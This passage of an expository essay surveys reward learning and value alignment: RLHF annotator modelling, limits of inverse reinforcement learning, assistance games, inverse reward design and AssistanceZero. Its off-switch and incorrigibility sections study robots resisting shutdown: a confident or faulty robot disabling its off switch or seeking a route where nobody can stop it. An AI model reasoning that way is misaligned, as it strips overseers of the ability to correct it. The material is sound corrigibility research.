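The formula treats the people who compare answers as a single person with consistent preferences. *PEBS* (2026) describes how RLHF fits one reward to many annotators' pooled choices, even though the annotators use rating scales differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the common remedy of giving each annotator a separate β. That helps if some annotators are more careful than others, but not if they want different things. Even one person may prefer A to B, B to C and C to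 A, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out, because a different quality decides each comparison. No reward function can fit all three of those preferences.

### Why behavior alone is not enough

All these methods assume that they know how people's choices depend on their rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens without that assumption. They call the process that turns a reward into behavior a *planner*, which includes all of a person's biases and mistakes:

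behavior = planner(reward)

The robot sees only the person's behavior, and for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. Suppose someone always leans away from hot coffee. They may dislike being burned and act sensibly, want to be burned but always choose the worst action for getting it, or want nothing and lean away regardless. All three explanations predict the same behavior in every situation, so watching the person for longer can't separate them.

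Choosing the simplest explanation does not help identify the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra instructions, so the explanation that a person wants to be burned is about as simple as the explanation that they don't. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest of all, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. A realistic account that includes all of a person's particular biases is probably much longer, although Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it.

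The result does not show that IRL fails in practice. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as reasonable behavior, and that a machine needs such assumptions too.

### What happens when the assumptions are wrong

The noisily rational model is one such assumption, and the effect of getting it wrong depends on the kind of error. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarizes theoretical results showing that a wrong model of behavior almost always leads to a wrong reward function, and that with continuous actions even a tiny error in the model can cause an enormous error in the reward.

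But some errors do little harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a learner that is wrong only about β, which describes how random the person's choices are. The learner then infers the true reward multiplied by a constant, which leaves the order of the options unchanged. For small mismatches in β, the resulting loss grows roughly with the square of the mismatch. A wrong β does more harm when a robot combines several kinds of evidence, because it gives one kind too much weight.

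People may also still be learning what they like, as when someone tries different genres of film. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove that what the robot can learn depends on how the person learns. If the robot knows only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks toward zero, it can learn which option is best, but no method can guarantee learning how much better it is than the others. If the person is noisily rational with a known β, and their own estimates of the rewards converge on the truth, the robot can work out the differences in reward from how often they pick each option. This works because the person keeps making mistakes, and chooses a slightly worse option more often than a much worse one.

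### More feedback and learned models of error

Using several kinds of feedback helps answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument only with a further assumption, such as that people make fewer mistakes in comparisons than in demonstrations. The argument already allows the robot to know everything the person would do in every situation, which includes any pushes, answers and instructions. Extra feedback can still solve narrower problems. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that comparisons between two answers cannot reveal the mix of preferences among annotators, and that rankings of three or more are necessary.

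A robot could instead learn from data what mistakes people make. *Supervised Reward Inference* trains on behavior for which the reward is already known, and these known rewards take the place of an assumption about people's mistakes. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes apparently irrational behavior to imperfect memory and infers a person's memory limits from what they do. Its model of memory is probably too simple for real people, and the method assumes that the person knows how their environment works.

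Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to detect likely mistakes. They took questions that tend to trigger known biases, such as whether a woman with a history of activism is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Most people choose feminist bank teller, though she must be at least as likely to be a bank teller. They then simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The language model estimated how likely each choice was to reflect a bias, and the method lowered β for the choices that probably did.

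After training, the language model gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time on the larger of two sets of questions, compared with 42.4% before training and only about 1.7% after training with a fixed β. Lowering β for every comparison can't solve the problem, because it reduces the weight of correct and biased choices equally, so the biased choices still outnumber the correct ones.

The method still depends on a judgment about which choices are mistakes. The researchers tuned it on questions with known answers, including 20 examples of each bias, which they used to correct the judging model where it tended to get the direction wrong. For the 21 biases that this model recognized more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four that it recognized less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by no more than one point.

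## Inverse reward design, assistance games and the link to value alignment

Even after a robot has worked out what someone probably wants, it has to decide what to do while it is still unsure. This is part of *value alignment*, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want, even when their instructions are incomplete or mistaken. Dragan has worked on it with Stuart Russell and Pieter Abbeel, two other faculty members of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). CHAI launched at Berkeley in August 2016 with a $5.6 million grant from the Open Philanthropy Project, according to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*.

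The center's first months overlapped with the first known run of the course, which Dragan taught in fall 2016. In June 2016, Dragan, Russell, Abbeel and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a doctoral student, posted *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The same four posted *The Off-Switch Game* on November 24, and a year later they and Smitha Milli posted *Inverse Reward Design*. Russell and Dragan co-chaired the committee for Hadfield-Menell's thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

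### Assistance games

The first of these papers identifies two flaws in using IRL to help someone. A robot that watches people in the morning may learn that coffee is rewarding, but it shouldn't try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed aim of maximizing the person's reward. The second flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes the person is acting alone, but someone who just makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches doesn't teach it much. They would teach it more by showing it where the spare supplies are, and the robot might learn more by asking what a button is for.

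An *assistance game*, which the paper calls a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game, allows for both:

M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of states, and A_H and A_R are the sets of actions available to the person and the robot. T gives the probability of each next state after both have acted. Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, each describing something the person might want, and R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is the reward if θ is the true parameter. P₀ gives the probability of each pair of starting state and θ, and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less.

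The game starts with a randomly drawn state and θ, and only the person sees θ. At every step, both the person and the robot see the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. The person therefore benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, without a separate reward for teaching or learning. CHAI (2020) presents the assistance game as one formal version of its general approach, in which machines have no fixed, known objective and learn about people's preferences as they run.

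A small example from the paper shows why an efficient person can be a poor teacher. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, for example, the person very slightly prefers staples.

- Two staples are the best choice for a person acting alone, and are worth 1.02. A robot using IRL learns only that θ is below 0.5. It plans for the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. The total is 46.92.
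- One of each is worth 1. The robot concludes that the person likes both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total is 51.

The person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. One of each is the better choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55), but a person acting alone would choose it only if θ were exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then compared the two kinds of demonstration on a grid, using a simulated person. The person steered for the first half of each run, and then the robot started from a random square and steered by the rewards it had inferred with maximum-entropy IRL. In their illustrated example, the expert went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other areas, while the teacher visited both rewarding areas. Over 500 random sets of reward parameters, with 3 or 10 features, teaching did better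 on all three measures (F > 962, p < 0.0001), including how much reward the robot lost by not knowing the true parameters.

Teaching worked best when the robot modeled the person as moderately noisy. A robot that models the person as random learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that models the person as perfect can't distinguish between reward functions that share a best path. The teacher is doing what a legible robot arm does, with the roles reversed, a comparison the researchers also make. No people took part, so the experiment shows how people should teach such a robot but doesn't test whether they teach that way.

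### Reducing two players to one

The only private information in an assistance game is θ, which never changes. This makes the best pair of strategies easier to find than when both partners have private information, since each then generally has to consider everything the other may have seen. The game can be recast as the problem of an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "if you strongly prefer staples, make two; otherwise make one of each". Because the coordinator is a single decision-maker with a partly hidden state, its problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is well studied. The state is the pair (s, θ), so there are |S| × |Θ| possible states. The robot can therefore act optimally by tracking only the current s and its probabilities for θ.

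The number of rules is still a problem. With 3 actions and 10 possible values of θ, the coordinator has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules to choose from at every step. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, including Dragan, used the fact that the person has full information to reduce the complexity by an exponential factor. Their method also relaxes the assumption that the person is rational. Another weakness of the reduction to one player is that it lets the person and the robot agree on their strategies in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede is infeasible in reality.

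### The off-switch game

A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, since, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* asks when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

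Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that U is 5 and a 30% chance that it is −5. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the person knows U and chooses rationally, they will block the action when it would do harm. Waiting is then worth 3.5 on average, so the robot has no reason to disable the switch.

This depends on the robot being unsure and the person being reliable. A robot that is certain U is 5 gains nothing by waiting, and does worse if there is any chance that the person will press the switch by mistake. If the person chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 3.5 − 5*e* to the unsure robot. This is less than 2 once *e* is above 0.3, so the robot should then not wait. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the toddler an off switch.

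Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be too unsure to pick useful actions. The game also gives the robot only one source of information about U, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon study a person with limited rationality and again find that the robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

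### When the robot's model is wrong

These results assume that the truth is among the possibilities the robot considers. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a game where this assumption fails. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one robot out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot believe the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. This robot takes the risky action whatever the person says, because nothing it could learn about θ would make the safe one look better. In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the risky action loses 50. These losses lower the average by 2.5, and since no game can gain more than 2, the average is negative however the person plays.

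An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot believes that carrying on is worth at least 2 and stopping is worth 0. If engineers hard-code the robot to stop on command, the person can order the safe action and then stop any robot that disobeys. That yields 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot may take a route on which nobody can stop it, if it can find one.

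The natural reply is to include the error among the possibilities the robot considers. If the robot knew that its reward function had a 10% chance of a sign error, it would start with a 5% probability that the risky action was worth −50. If the action were worth −50, the person would almost certainly order the robot to stop. Otherwise, they would give that order only by mistake, which happens less than 1% of the time in Carey's model. The order would therefore raise the robot's probability that the action was worth −50 from 5% to more than 80%, and the robot would stop.

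Carey answers that designers would have to anticipate every kind of error that could matter, and that no computer can reason about all possible worlds and values. This seems right. Uncertainty protects people from the mistakes that designers thought of, and a shutdown button is mainly needed for the others. The objection is therefore a reason not to treat uncertainty as a replacement for the button. It doesn't favor a robot that is certain of its reward function, since that robot would ignore the button too.

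*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) solves a narrower problem, in which the robot's model is accurate but the person still can't correct the robot. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes. The first needs two more blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants the first and puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the second would also have done this half the time, so a robot using IRL that started with a 20% probability for the first shape now gives it 33%. It therefore puts a block on top and finishes the wrong shape. If the person had put a block on top instead, the robot would have added one at the side, with the same result.

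A robot does better if it expects the person to be teaching it. When the person starts with a side block, the robot infers that they want the first shape, because someone who wanted the second would have started with the top block, which fits only the second shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this works in games where sending such signals does not reduce the reward and the person is almost perfectly rational. The true goal must still be one that the robot has considered, so the method does not answer Carey's objection.

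### Inverse reward design

Designers also leave things out. Suppose an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that will cross dirt and grass, and the robot later comes to lava. The written function has no sensible value for lava, so a robot that takes it literally may drive straight in. *Inverse reward design* (IRD) treats the written function as evidence about the one the engineer intended:

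P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × w*·φ̃)

Here w* stands for the intended weights, w̃ for the written ones and M̃ for the environment the engineer had in mind. φ̃ is the average amount of each feature when a robot follows w̃ in M̃, so w*·φ̃ is how good that behavior is by the engineer's own standards. This is the noisily rational model again, with reward functions as the options. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β × w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

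Z(w*) adds up the exponential for every reward function the engineer might have written. Calculating it exactly would require planning the robot's behavior for each of these functions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either estimate it from a sample of them or run maximum-entropy IRL as if the robot had received β demonstrations of the behavior.

If M̃ contains no lava, the amount of lava in φ̃ is zero, so the intended weight on lava affects neither the exponential nor Z. The robot therefore learns about dirt and grass from the written function, but nothing about lava.

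The robot still has to decide how to act on that uncertainty. Suppose a shortcut over unfamiliar terrain adds 4 units of reward, but there is a 20% chance that the terrain reduces reward by 10. The expected gain is 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 2, so a planner that maximizes expected reward takes the shortcut. The worst case is 4 − 10 = −6, so a planner that maximizes worst-case reward goes around.

The researchers chose worst-case planning, in which the robot samples possible weights from its posterior and looks for the trajectory that does best under the least favorable of them. The robot's caution depends on the sample. With ten draws in the shortcut example, there is an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of them makes the terrain costly, in which case the robot crosses it. Taking the worst case separately at each step was more reliable than taking it once for the whole trajectory, probably because no single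 draw then has to be pessimistic about every kind of terrain.

They tested IRD in Lavaland, a simulated grid. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. There were four versions:

- The robot had a feature that identified lava, but nothing in training showed what its weight should be.
- The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, lava looked like grass to one and like the target to the other.
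- The robot had no lava feature, only 50 numbers describing each square. The written reward came from a linear model fitted to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target, with values of 0.1, −0.2 and 1.
- The robot had the same 50 numbers, but a classifier first labeled each square as dirt, grass or target.

The researchers counted the runs in which the robot entered lava. Robots using IRD reliably avoided lava in the first two versions and also avoided it in the third, although nobody had built a feature for lava. The fourth was much harder for every method, partly because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target.

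A worst-case planner also avoids good surprises, such as the researchers' example of a giant pot of gold. Their model also assumes that designers' errors are random, and their experiments involved no human designers. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to doing better. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues asked such questions by having the designer compare reward functions chosen to be informative. Their method substantially outperformed IRD in new environments.

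### Assistance games since 2022

CHAI (2022) still described its work on assistance games with real people as "first forays". AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant, plays a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, each a different house, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. The player and the assistant share a reward of 1 for each correct block placed or removed and −1 for each wrong one.

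Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but its assistants built at most about 7% of the house. Early in training, most of an assistant's guesses are wrong, so it learns to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead uses a neural network to predict the finished house and the player's next moves, and a search like the one in the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

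With a simulated player, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built 3% and reduced the player's actions only to 241. Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

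This is good evidence that large assistance games can be solved, but the players had a blueprint of the house on their screens, and people rarely know what they want in that much detail. The researchers also did not compare their assistant with one trained by full RLHF, which is hard to apply to the game.

They suggested treating chat messages as actions to train language models in the same way. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a language model without further training. The assistant estimates how much better it would do with the answer to a question than by acting now, and asks only if that gain exceeds a penalty for asking. In planning household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth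 as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, it often found no benefit in asking first. The users were also language models, so the results may not carry over to people.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person and an assistant who play many rounds while the person's preferences change. Their algorithms run efficiently and, over enough rounds, achieve at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have achieved. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which nobody has shown. The guarantee also requires the person to follow an algorithm.

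### Was it an alignment course?

The Berkeley course is better described as one on human-robot interaction that taught some of the methods alignment researchers use than as an alignment course. Its catalogue entry mentions neither alignment nor safety, though the methods are largely the same. Assistance games and IRD both build on the noisily rational model and IRL, and the 2016 class studied maximum-entropy IRL with a teacher who was publishing on alignment that semester. The University of Utah's *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment*, apparently from fall 2023, covers much of the same material. Daniel Brown's schedule for it lists maximum-entropy IRL and the paper by Jeon, Milli and Dragan on reward-rational choice. It puts the CIRL paper under optimal teaching and the IRD paper under problems with specifying rewards, and Hadfield-Menell gave a guest lecture. The Utah course also has sessions on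 ethics, on checking whether a system is aligned and on existential risk from AI, none of which appear in the Berkeley catalogue entry.

The course's reading lists could change that judgment, but there is no evidence that Dragan assigned the CIRL, off-switch or IRD papers in any year. The readings Seita names from 2016 include none of the three. The CIRL paper was available that fall, and the off-switch paper came out near the end of the semester. The IRD paper came out a year later, so only later classes could have read it.
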